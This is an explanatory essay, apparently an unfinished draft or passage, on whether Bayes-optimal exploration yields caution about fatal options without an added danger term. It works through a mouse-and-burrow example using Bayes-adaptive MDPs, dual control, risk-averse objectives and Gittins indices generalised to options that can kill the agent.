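# Whether Bayes-optimal exploration is cautious without a separate danger term

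## The question and the ideas it needs

In decision theory and machine learning, exploration means trying options whose outcomes the agent does not yet know. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a program. Most of the theory concerns agents for which a bad result does little harm and provides useful information. Some untried options may kill the agent, though, and then it cannot use what it learned. In Bayesian decision theory, an agent weighs each option by the probabilities it gives to the different ways the world might be. This defines a best way to explore even when death is possible. It is less obvious whether such an agent would hold back from possibly fatal places, or whether it would also need something like fear.

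A mouse at the mouth of an unfamiliar burrow may find food, nothing or a predator inside. DeGregorio, Veon and Massey (2022), in *Wildlife associates of nine‐banded armadillo (Dasypus novemcinctus) burrows in Arkansas*, set cameras at 35 armadillo burrows and recorded mice and rats going inside, as well as bobcats, foxes and a ratsnake. Prey can survive meeting a predator underground. *Killing behaviors in rodents* reports that gopher snakes often enter the burrows of California ground squirrels, which make up 44% of the snakes' food by weight, but the squirrel often kills the snake when they fight there. The mouse also has good reasons to go in, since an animal may learn about food, shelter and mates by exploring (*The exploratory behaviour of rats in the hole-board apparatus*).

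### States, rewards and the price of death

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as standing at the entrance or sitting inside beside a pile of seeds. An action is something it can do there, such as going in, waiting, sniffing or going home. A reward is a number that measures how good the result of one step is, such as the number of meals the mouse eats. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, including situations that differ only in what the agent has seen so far. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a world that lists its states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual goal as finding the policy with the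 highest expected total reward.

When the future has no fixed end, that total usually includes a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) build on earlier work by Sozou and interpret γ as the chance of surviving each step, rather than as impatience. With γ = 0.99, the agent has a 37% chance of being alive after 100 steps, so a meal due then is worth 37% as much as a meal now. The hazard, the rate at which the chance of survival falls, is −ln γ, or about 1% per step in this example.

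An agent may also be unsure how dangerous its world is. Fedus and colleagues repeat Sozou's result that if an agent's uncertainty about the hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). If k is 1%, that chance is 50% after 100 steps and 9% after 1,000. If the hazard were known to be exactly 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps would be only about 1 in 22,000. The uncertain agent's chance is higher because its world may be much safer than average, and long survival is common in such worlds.

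This background hazard is the same whatever the agent does, so by itself it gives the mouse no reason to prefer the seed patch to the burrow. The burrow's hazard belongs to one action. To represent it, the model needs a lethal state: a state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no further reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, offer much the same reading of an agent's destruction, as all future rewards being 0, in a setting where rewards run from 0 to 1. Death then carries no special mark of badness. It costs the agent exactly what it would have earned by living. A mouse that gets one meal per step can expect a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) meals, which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and only 10 when γ is 0.9. (If life brought mostly negative rewards, death would count as an improvement, so the whole approach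 assumes that the agent has something to lose.)

A lethal state is the simplest case of a trap, which is a set of states from which the agent can no longer reach some better ones. A mouse that falls into a pit with a small, steady supply of food is in a trap, even though it survives. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap by its effect on regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy would have. Once the agent is in a trap, its regret grows at least in proportion to time. Much research assumes there are no traps. Cohen and colleagues observe that if an agent can always get from any state to any other, every mistake is recoverable and there is no real danger.

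### Beliefs, and the reasons to explore

The mouse does not know which world it is in. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible worlds before seeing any evidence, and its posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. Suppose the prior is 30% for food, 60% for an empty burrow and 10% for a predator. The mouse listens at the entrance and hears nothing. If a predator would make a noise half the time, and food and an empty burrow are always silent, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a predator falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%.

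This kind of ignorance is different from chance in a known world. If the mouse knew that the roof fell in on one visit in twenty, the danger would also be 5%, but listening would not reduce it.

At each step the agent can exploit, which means acting on what it already knows to collect reward, or explore, which means acting to learn more. An agent that only exploits may spend its life at a poor seed patch without finding the full burrow ten metres away. If it explores all the time, it learns a lot but collects little food. The value of a discovery depends on how much time the agent has left to use it.

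A Bayesian agent judges both by a single standard, expected total reward under its prior. Its Bayes-optimal policy maximizes that expectation, taking into account what the agent will learn along the way. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), such an agent explores only when exploring improves its expected return given the prior. Finding the policy means planning in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a larger problem in which each state combines the physical state with the agent's current belief.

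An agent can lose far more by exploring when some states are lethal. If the mouse enters an empty burrow, it loses a few minutes, which it can make up later, but if the burrow is occupied, it may lose every later meal. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that most solutions to the exploration problem measure all outcomes on a single scale of reward, so that later gains can make up for early losses, and warns that an agent may die before those gains arrive.

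An agent with no prior knowledge can face a choice in which no learning rule guarantees a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" world with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand tells them apart. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption that errors are recoverable, that the agent knows something in advance, or that someone will help it. A prior is a form of advance knowledge that gives the agent a basis for choosing, but it may be wrong and does not guarantee a good result.

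### What counts as caution

Caution is easiest to test if we define it by behaviour. An agent is cautious about an unvisited state if it declines to enter, delays, or gives up reward to check first, but would have entered at once if the state could not be lethal.

The second half of that definition is needed because a mouse that stays out of the burrow may have already eaten. Biologists have the same problem when they measure neophobia, the fear of new things, by timing how long an animal takes to approach a novel object or place. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, note that the delay may also reflect how motivated the animal is to explore. In a model, we can separate caution from low motivation by moving the prior's 10% for a predator to the empty burrow and leaving the 30% for food unchanged. The mouse's earlier hesitation was caution if it now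 walks straight in, but if it still stays out, the trip wasn't worthwhile even without the risk of a predator.

The definition doesn't refer to feelings, so a program can meet it. It also doesn't settle whether holding back is wise, so an agent that starves beside a safe, well-stocked burrow may be very cautious. Listening at the entrance also counts as caution when the mouse does it only because of the predator, since it could have spent that time eating.

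Some of the technical literature uses "cautious" for nearly the opposite behaviour. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, call the exploration of PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct) algorithms "extremely cautious". These algorithms come with a proof that, with high probability, they act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Such an algorithm treats any action it has not tried often enough as highly valuable, and keeps trying it until the estimates are reliable. This behaviour is better described as thorough. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) describes the usual result as over-exploring, with low reward for a long time.

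### Three forms of danger term

A danger term is anything added to expected reward to discourage risk. The meals a mouse loses by dying are not a danger term, because expected reward already excludes them.

One way to build a danger term is to add a penalty to the reward. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained a "fear model" to predict the probability that a catastrophe is close, and used its output to lower the value the agent learns to expect. They did this because agents built on neural networks tend to forget about catastrophic states as their policy changes, and so keep going back to them. The penalty also changes which policy is best, and they bound how much average reward the agent can lose as a result.

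A fear model of that kind needs examples of danger to learn from. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a few such examples. A memory network compares the agent's recent states with the stored examples and generates an internal reward that deters the agent when the two are similar. They tested this in a simulated world where death ends the episode without any signal, so the agent gets no bad score to learn from.

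A designer can instead leave the rewards alone and change what the agent maximises. One risk-averse objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst given fraction of outcomes. Suppose a trip to the burrow brings 10 meals with probability 95% and none with probability 5%, while the seed patch brings 8 for certain. The burrow's expected value is 9.5 meals, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the burrow. The worst tenth of burrow outcomes is half successes and half failures, with an average of 5 meals, so an agent that maximises CVaR at 10% chooses the seed patch. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average and the risk aversion disappears. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review several related approaches, including planning for the single worst case and capping expected harm. Another approach is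 to penalise variance, which counts unexpectedly large amounts of food against an option as well as unexpectedly small ones.

Animals also have built-in avoidance responses, which act on behaviour directly. Mice and rats flee or freeze when a dark shape expands overhead. *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that they can respond in as little as 250 milliseconds, which suggests that the brain does little processing first. In the model of Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, a separate fear system learns where punishment occurs and pushes the agent towards withdrawal, while an ordinary learner pursues reward. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the fear system influences behaviour. With the weight fixed at 0.9, the simulated agent failed to pursue its goal and also did badly on safety.

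It can be hard to tell a danger term from a pessimistic prior by behavior alone. Mahajan and Seymour describe neophobia as a pessimistic starting value for anything new, and *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) makes the related point that a prior can encode optimism or pessimism about unknown states. One way to separate them is to imagine telling the agent the true odds. Its prior then no longer affects its choice, but a penalty or a CVaR objective still does, as it did between the burrow and the seeds. This test leaves some cases unclear. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues also tried a fear weight that falls as the agent's predictions improve, much as a belief would weaken with evidence. The weight settled at 0.42 instead of zero because moves in that world still went astray one time in ten.

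### Three questions

The question is whether caution follows from a prior and expected reward alone. An agent with no danger term would show this clearly if it stayed out of the burrow or stopped to listen, but walked straight in once its prior no longer included a predator. The size of the effect matters as much as its existence. If the agent's behaviour changed only when death was very likely or its future was very long, the result would be true but of little use.

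Do optimism bonuses lose this caution? An optimism bonus is extra reward, or an inflated estimate of value, that a designer gives to states and actions the agent knows little about. Designers use these bonuses partly because, as Kolter and Ng explain, nobody can compute the exact Bayesian policy except in very restricted cases. An unexplored burrow would get a bonus. Whether the agent remains cautious about entering it may depend largely on whether the value estimate, before the bonus, already accounts for the predator.

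A prior might not do everything that a danger term does. Fear does more for an animal than make it hold back at a burrow. When a shadow passes overhead, a mouse has a fraction of a second to act, which leaves little time for any kind of planning. Animals also differ from one another. To account for how individual mice approach a new object, Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, gave their model both a prior over hazards and a CVaR objective. The prior also needs a source, because a mouse that dies in a burrow cannot use that experience to learn how often burrows are fatal.

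## How planning over beliefs makes an agent cautious

When a mouse enters a strange burrow, it changes both its location and what it knows. Control engineers encountered the same double effect around 1960, when they were trying to steer systems and knew only roughly how those systems would respond to the controls. Alexander Feldbaum named the problem dual control. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) explains that an input has a dual effect when it moves the system and also changes how well the controller can estimate it.

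The method scores each possible input by adding three costs. The first is what the input would cost if nothing were uncertain. The second, the caution cost, covers the harm that present uncertainty can do. The third, the probing cost, covers the harm from uncertainty that remains when later decisions are made, so an informative input lowers it. The caution and probing costs both come from a single equation for the lowest expected total cost, so neither is added by hand.

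In an example from Bar-Shalom and Tse, a controller had to keep a quantity near zero for two steps without knowing how strongly it responds to an input. The controller learns more from a large first input, but the effect of that input is also harder to predict. A controller that ignored its uncertainty would have used a first input of 2.53. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated 10,000 runs for each candidate input and found that 1.63 was best. In another case, the response was as likely to be negative as positive. A controller that ignored this uncertainty would apply no input and learn nothing, with an average loss of 24.1. The best first input, 1.67, reduced the average loss to 17.6. Accounting for uncertainty can therefore make a controller either more cautious or more willing to experiment.

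Some of that caution comes from squaring the errors, which gives an unpredictable result a larger expected penalty than a predictable one with the same average. A mouse that simply adds up meals has no such reason to avoid uncertainty, so any caution it shows has to come from the meals it would lose by dying.

### A state that includes what the agent believes

Bellman and Kalaba laid the mathematical groundwork in 1959 in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*. To handle decisions whose outcomes have unknown probabilities, they made the decision-maker's knowledge part of the state. The state combines the physical situation with an "information pattern", and each decision changes both. Martin worked on planning methods for such problems in the 1960s. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied ways to compute the solutions and used the current name for these problems, Bayes-adaptive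 Markov decision processes (BAMDPs).

A BAMDP state is a pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the belief. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues call this pair a hyper-state in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), and recent work such as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses the term. The actions are the same as before. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, but it knows its own belief, and Bayes' rule determines how that belief will change after any observation. It can therefore calculate the probability of every next pair, which lets it treat learning in an unknown world as planning in a known but much larger one.

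The value of a pair obeys a Bellman equation, which defines the value of being somewhere in terms of the values of the places that could come next:

V*(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V*(s′, b′) ]

Here V*(s, b) is the highest expected total reward available to an agent in state s with belief b. R(s, b, a) is the immediate reward it expects from action a, averaged over the worlds it thinks possible. P(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of ending up in s′, averaged in the same way. If the mouse assigns 10% probability to worlds where entering the burrow kills it, its probability of dying on entry is 10%. The sum runs over everything that could happen next, and γ discounts future reward by one step.

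Learning enters the calculation only through b′, the belief the agent will hold after seeing s′. The value of each outcome includes the value of the better choices that this belief will allow. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write that an optimal agent must "plan through its own learning". They describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with reliable food, next to a bush that has a 10% chance of being better. If γ gives future rewards enough weight, the caterpillar should check the bush, because it can stay there if the bush is better and otherwise return to the weed permanently. If γ is small, it should keep eating where it is.

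The caterpillar can always come back, but if the bush might kill it, the equation still needs no new term, because V*(dead, b) = 0 for every belief b. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that an agent doesn't need a state labelled "dead" either. In their model, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the chance that no further observation arrives. They proved that every policy then has the same value it would have if the shortfall led to a state that gives zero reward forever.

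A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it does best on average across possible worlds, weighted by the prior. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) notes that such a policy is the best one if the prior gives the true odds of each world, but may not be the best one for the world the agent is actually in. The number of pairs grows so fast with each step ahead that exact solutions are practical only for small problems. The next problem is small enough to solve by hand.

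### One burrow, worked in full

Suppose the mouse has a home patch that provides 1 meal per step. Nearby is a burrow it has never visited. With probability p, entering kills it. If the burrow isn't lethal, it has a 20% chance of holding a store that provides 3 meals per step from then on. Otherwise it is empty, and the mouse spends one step there without food and goes home. Lethal, stocked and empty burrows look the same from outside.

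If the mouse stays at home, it eats one meal and learns nothing about the burrow, so its state and beliefs are the same as before. The best action is therefore also the same, so an agent that stays once will stay forever, and staying is worth 1/(1 − γ).

Entering leads to one of three pairs. The mouse may be dead, which is worth 0. It may be beside a store that it now knows about, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). Or it may have found nothing, in which case it loses a step and then lives at home, for a total of γ/(1 − γ). The average is

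(1 − p) × [0.2 × 3/(1 − γ) + 0.8 × γ/(1 − γ)] = (1 − p)(0.6 + 0.8γ)/(1 − γ)

The mouse should enter when this is more than 1/(1 − γ). The two are equal at the highest risk of death it will accept:

p* = 1 − 1/(0.6 + 0.8γ)

| γ | Value of staying | Value of entering a burrow that cannot be lethal | Highest acceptable risk, p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.2 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 139.2 | 28% |
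| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,399.2 | 28.5% |

At γ = 0.5, future rewards count for so little that even a perfectly safe burrow is only just worth a visit, so the mouse accepts no risk. As γ rises, it becomes more willing to explore, which is the usual pattern. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites Gittins indices as the clearest illustration of this pattern. In this example, though, the increase soon levels off, and p* never exceeds 2/7, or about 28.6%.

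Suppose staying at home is worth L. If the mouse survives the visit, it has a 20% chance of gaining 2L and an 80% chance of losing one meal, so it gains 0.4L − 0.8 on average. If it dies, it loses L. With a longer future, L grows and the expected loss of 0.8 meals becomes negligible. But the 0.4L it could gain and the L it could lose grow at the same rate, so patience doesn't make the risk of death matter less.

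In the same example, planning for what it will learn can make the mouse more willing to explore. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the burrow can't be lethal. Committing in advance to live in the burrow, whatever the mouse found there, would be worth only 60 meals, against 100 for staying home. A visit is worth 139.2 meals because the mouse will see what is there and go home if it finds nothing. An agent that planned as though it would never learn would stay out of every burrow of this kind, safe or not, and we could easily mistake that for caution.

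The Bayes-optimal mouse has no fear penalty or dislike of risk, yet it is cautious about entering the burrow because it might die there. With p at 40% and γ = 0.99, staying at home is worth 100 meals and entering is worth 83.5, so the mouse stays. If that 40% is moved from death to an empty burrow, and the overall chance of a store stays at 12%, entering is worth 123.1 meals and the mouse enters. Only the possibility of death kept it out.

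The effect is real, but the threshold is high. This mouse will accept up to a 28% chance of dying for a 20% chance of tripling its income. If an expected-reward agent could be cautious only by refusing to enter, it would look reckless at any risk an animal is likely to meet.

### Looking before entering

A mouse usually has more choices than going in or staying out. Suppose it can first look inside and learn for certain whether the burrow is lethal, though not whether it holds food. With p at 40% and γ at 0.99, there is a 60% chance that the mouse sees no danger and enters, expecting 139.2 meals. Otherwise it goes home to its 100. The average is 123.5 meals, 23.5 more than it would get by staying at home without looking. A mouse that would otherwise stay at home would therefore go without food for as many as 21 steps in order to look.

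The value of information is the extra reward an agent can expect from being able to act on what it learns. Bar-Shalom and Tse note that a controller can calculate this value before the observation arrives, because it already has probabilities for what it might observe. Solving the Bellman equation includes this calculation automatically, since looking is one more action that leads to new beliefs.

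Looking first is the best choice over a far wider range of risks than refusing to enter. If looking takes one step without food, the mouse looks first whenever p is between about 1.4% and 97%. Below that range it enters without looking, and above that range it stays home without looking. At a 5% risk, a mouse that couldn't look would enter, and entering would be worth 132.2 meals. Looking first raises that to 135.9. A mouse that knew the burrow couldn't be lethal would never look first.

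Real checks are less reliable. Suppose the mouse can only listen, and a lethal occupant makes a noise in half of all steps, independently of the steps before. Each silent step halves the odds of death, so the risk falls from 40% to 25%, then 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%. The risk is below 28% after the first silent step, so a mouse that could listen only once would then go in. But another step of listening reduces the value of the mouse's future by only about 1%, and is worthwhile as long as the risk is above roughly 2.7%. The best plan is to listen for up to five steps, go home at the first noise, and enter if all five are silent, when the remaining risk is 2%. Before the mouse begins, this plan is worth 117.5 meals.

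The mouse waits at the entrance for five steps and then goes in. An observer might well say that it was afraid and then got over it, but the model contains only meals, probabilities and a discount factor.

Adding risk aversion can eliminate this kind of checking. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) analyses an agent that values a gamble by one of its poorer outcomes instead of by the average. The agent can stay in a safe state for a modest reward, or probe on the way to an action that gives a large reward in one possible world and none in another. If the good world is too unlikely, the agent values the gamble at zero and stays where it is. The safe state produces the same observations in both worlds, so the agent's belief never changes and it never probes. A Bayes-optimal agent can also refuse forever, as the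 mouse does at 40% when it has no way to check, but it will check whenever it expects to gain more reward from checking than it loses.

### How caution fades, and for whom

In the example so far, the mouse learns nothing about one burrow from surviving another. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say it is common to treat the unknown probabilities for each state and action as independent, because this keeps the calculations simple. But burrows in the same field may well have something in common, such as how many snakes live nearby.

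Suppose that every burrow has the same unknown hazard h, and that the mouse's prior for h is Beta(1, 9). A Beta distribution describes belief about an unknown probability, and its two numbers work like counts. Here it is as if the mouse had already seen one lethal entry and nine safe ones, so the average hazard is 10%. Bellman and Kalaba also used two counts to represent a whole distribution over an unknown probability in one of their examples. Each safe entry adds one to the second number, so after ten safe entries the belief is Beta(1, 19) and the average hazard has fallen to 5%.

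The mouse now also checks less. At γ = 0.99, with only one more burrow like the earlier one to consider, it would give up 10 meals for a perfect look when the hazard is 10%, but only 5 meals when the hazard is 5%. This drop comes from the change in evidence, not from a timer or habituation rule.

Under the same prior, however, only 47% of mice survive all ten entries (9/10 × 10/11 × … × 18/19 = 9/19). The other 53% die first and cannot learn from their deaths, so every mouse that is still updating its belief has seen only safe entries.

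Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over a mixture of all computable worlds. Each time AIXI survives a real risk of death, it shifts belief from the dangerous world it is in to a version of that world without the danger. Only its death could have shifted belief the other way. In the long run, its estimated chance of dying on its actual path goes to zero, however dangerous that path is.

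A surviving mouse is right to relax if the prior gives the true odds. Across many fields with hazards distributed as Beta(1, 9), those where a mouse has survived ten entries have an average hazard of 5%. But every mouse that has survived ten entries will estimate a 5% hazard, even in a field where it is 10%, so mice in the most dangerous fields will face more risk than they expect.

Caution doesn't fade at all when the agent avoids the risk entirely. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so it never sees anything that separates the world with a deadly cliff from the world without one, and it goes on believing that the jump might kill it. This belief protects the agent if the cliff is real, but a mouse that wrongly believes a safe burrow is lethal also keeps its belief, because it never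 goes in.

A shared hazard can also make the mouse bolder at the first entrance. In an endless row of burrows like the one above, with γ = 0.99, the mouse can keep trying until it finds a store. If the dangers are independent, it will still accept at most a 28% risk of death at each burrow. If instead either every burrow is lethal or none is, a mouse that survives the first one knows that all the others are safe, so its future is worth 288 meals instead of 139. It will therefore accept up to a 65% chance of death at the first entrance.

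### What the caution depends on

A Bayes-optimal agent is cautious only if its prior gives death enough weight. A mouse whose prior puts the risk of death at 1% will walk into a burrow that is certain to kill it, and that choice will be optimal given its prior. If the prior gives death zero probability, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, whatever the mouse hears at the entrance.

The agent must also have something to lose by dying. If the home patch yields 0.1 meals per step instead of 1, the mouse has little to lose, and at γ = 0.99 its highest acceptable risk jumps from 28% to 85%. Much of learning theory removes this loss by assuming that there are no traps. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), where the theory does allow traps, it usually assumes that the environment resets at the start of every episode. A fatal step then loses the agent only the rest of one episode.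 *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a related case, in which an agent gets a trial period whose rewards don't count. The agent can reasonably take more risks in that period than one whose every step counts from the beginning.

Martin and colleagues proved that when death is worth zero, an agent that knows its world avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are all negative. Moving the reward scale from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to reverse the agent's behaviour. Adding the same amount to every reward ordinarily doesn't change which policy is best, but here the value of death stays at zero while the other rewards shift.

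This is a problem for the idea that caution needs no danger term. Suppose the mouse gets 9 extra units of reward for every step it is alive, wherever it is. Home now gives 10, the store 12 and the empty burrow 9, with the gaps between them unchanged. Yet at γ = 0.99 the highest acceptable risk falls from 28% to under 4%. Martin and colleagues remark that the reward range in effect sets the strength of the drive for self-preservation. A designer could therefore make an agent as timid as they liked by raising its reward for each step it is alive.

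Whether those 9 units are a danger term depends on why they are included. If living brings the agent that much value through things other than food, the reward was incomplete without them and the extra caution is correct. If a designer adds them only to keep the agent out of burrows, they are a danger term, even if they are called something else. So the claim that expected reward produces caution by itself assumes that someone has already measured the value of the agent's life in the same units as its meals.

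The equation has no level of danger at which the agent always stops, because a large enough reward can outweigh the risk of death even when life is worth a lot. If the store provides 10 meals per step instead of 3, the mouse with γ = 0.99 accepts a 64% risk of death for the same one-in-five chance of finding the store.

### Good gambles with its life

A Bayes-optimal agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only the average outcome and ignores the spread. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with boxes of coloured marbles. One box always pays nothing, and the other gives gains or losses that average zero. A risk-averse agent takes the box that always pays nothing, but a Bayes-optimal agent has no preference.

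A Bayes-optimal agent is also neutral about ambiguity, the kind of uncertainty in which even the probabilities are unknown. For a mouse that will enter only once, a burrow whose roof is known to fall in on one visit in ten is the same bet as a burrow with an unknown hazard distributed as Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. An animal that feared the unfamiliar as such would prefer the known risk. Over several entries, the mouse has a reason to prefer the unknown hazard, because its chance of surviving ten visits is 47% when the same uncertain hazard applies to every visit and 35% when each visit carries a separate, known hazard of 10%.

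This caution is therefore different from a dislike of risk. The mouse stays out at 40% because entering has a worse average outcome than staying out, and it will risk its life when the average favors entering. If each entrance in the endless row of burrows has a known, independent risk of 5% and the mouse has no way to check, searching until it finds a store is worth 230 meals, more than twice as much as staying at home. The mouse therefore searches, even though about one such mouse in five dies before finding a store.

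A longer series of such gambles is even more dangerous. An agent that meets ten independent 5% risks, each with a high enough average return to justify it, will take all ten and have a 60% chance of surviving.

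## Gittins indices when trying an option can be fatal

When a mouse has only one burrow to consider, we can solve the Bellman equation by hand. With ten burrows and 20 possible states of knowledge about each, there are about 10 trillion combinations of beliefs to plan for. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that, for one family of problems, an agent can do exactly as well without planning over every combination. It computes one number for each option, using only what it knows about that option, and always takes the option with the highest number.

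This family of problems is called the multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. At each step the agent picks one option, or arm, collects a reward and learns something about that arm, while the other arms don't change. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) repeats Peter Whittle's story that Allied analysts worked on the problem during the Second World War and found it exhausting.

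The Gittins index shows how much an option's unknowns are worth to a Bayes-optimal agent, and how that value changes when trying the option might kill the agent.

### The price at which an agent gives up

Whittle later found a simple way to define the index. Suppose the mouse has one burrow to explore, and at any step it can retire and receive a one-time reward worth M meals. It explores if M is tiny and retires at once if M is huge. The index is the M at which it is indifferent between retiring now and exploring further. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) describe this as comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

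In the earlier burrow example, with γ = 0.9 and no possibility of death, the mouse has a 20% chance of finding a store worth 30 meals in total. Otherwise it loses a step and then retires, which is worth 0.9M. Exploring and retiring are equally good when M = 6 + 0.72M, so the index is 21.4 meals. The home patch is worth 10 meals, so the mouse explores.

Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, also give the index as a ratio:

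g = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Here τ is the number of steps the agent spends on the option before stopping, which must be at least one and can depend on what the agent finds. The numerator is the expected discounted reward before stopping, and the denominator is the expected discounted time. The ratio is therefore the best average income the option can provide, and it equals M(1 − γ). For the burrow, the best rule is to stay if there is a store and leave if there isn't, which yields 6 meals in 2.8 discounted steps, or 2.14 meals per step.

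### Where the bonus for the unknown comes from

The index is never lower than r₀, the expected reward of a single try. The agent can try once and stop, which makes the numerator r₀ and the denominator 1, and the best stopping rule does at least as well as that.

In the burrow, the expected reward for the first step is 0.6 meals, but the index is 2.14. The index is higher only because the mouse can go home if it finds nothing.

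This freedom makes long shots more valuable. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent has an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes, A and B, that each cost 1 to open. A has a 50% chance of holding 14, and B has a 20% chance of holding 18; otherwise each is empty. The agent can keep the contents of only one box. After subtracting the cost of opening, A is worth 6 on average and B is worth 2.6, but A's index is 12 and B's is 13. The best plan is to open B first, which yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for opening A first and 10 for stopping immediately.

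Lack of knowledge also raises the index more generally. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) cites a proof by Gittins and Wang that, among arms with the same expected immediate reward, the index is higher for those the agent knows less about. The proof covers two standard kinds of arm, one that pays out like a biased coin and one whose rewards follow a bell curve. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017), which applies the index to assigning patients to treatments, defines its "learning component" as the index minus the expected immediate reward. This component shrinks quickly towards zero as results come in.

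*Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors* (2017) writes both the Gittins index and the upper confidence bound (UCB) as immediate reward plus an exploration bonus. A UCB rule values each arm near the top of the plausible range for its average reward. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that the Gittins index is equivalent to a Bayesian version of this rule when the agent is sufficiently patient and rewards follow a bell curve. According to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), approximations to the Gittins index led to new rules that researchers could study without reference to their Bayesian origins.

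Good theory supports a positive bonus for unknown options, but the theory assumes that the agent can abandon any option after trying it.

### Dividing by the chance of the end

Suppose the burrow has a 10% chance of killing the mouse. A careless designer could model death as just another state in which the burrow has no food. The ordinary index would then be 20.6, barely lower than before, because in this model a mouse that dies loses one step and then goes home. By this calculation, the mouse should enter at any risk of death up to 76%.

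Sonin (2007), in *A Generalized Gittins Index for a Markov Chain and its Recursive Calculation*, showed how to repair the index. He treated γ as a chance of survival, so that the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. That chance can then differ from one state to another, so a burrow can be more dangerous than a seed patch. The generalised index is

α = max over τ of R/Q

R is the reward the agent expects to collect before it stops or dies, and Q is the probability that it dies before it stops. Dying includes the background chance of 1 − γ at each step, so Q is never zero. The index α is the largest ratio R/Q the agent can achieve by choosing when to stop. If every state is equally dangerous, α equals g/(1 − γ), where g is the ordinary ratio, so α and g rank options in the same order. The two can rank options differently when some states are more dangerous than others.

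Sonin proved that α is also the retirement payment at which the agent gives up. Suppose the agent plays on for a while and then, if it is still alive, accepts a payment k. It expects R + (1 − Q)k, which is more than k exactly when R/Q is more than k. The agent should therefore play on as long as some stopping rule has a ratio above k, and give up when k reaches the largest ratio available.

A third definition, by Katehakis and Veinott, gives the same number. The agent can return to the option's starting state at any time, and the index h is the value of doing so optimally. Each cycle earns R and leaves a 1 − Q chance of starting another, so h is the maximum of R + (1 − Q)h, and solving for h gives the maximum of R/Q. Sonin concludes that the index's "true meaning" is the ratio of reward to the chance of termination, rather than to time.

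### The dangerous raid comes last

The simplest case is older than Gittins's work. In 1960 Mitten and several others independently solved a problem about how to order a set of trials when any of them could end the process. Presman and Sonin, in *A Gittins Type Index Theorem for Randomly Evolving Graphs*, call this a second origin of the Gittins index and think Mitten never got proper credit.

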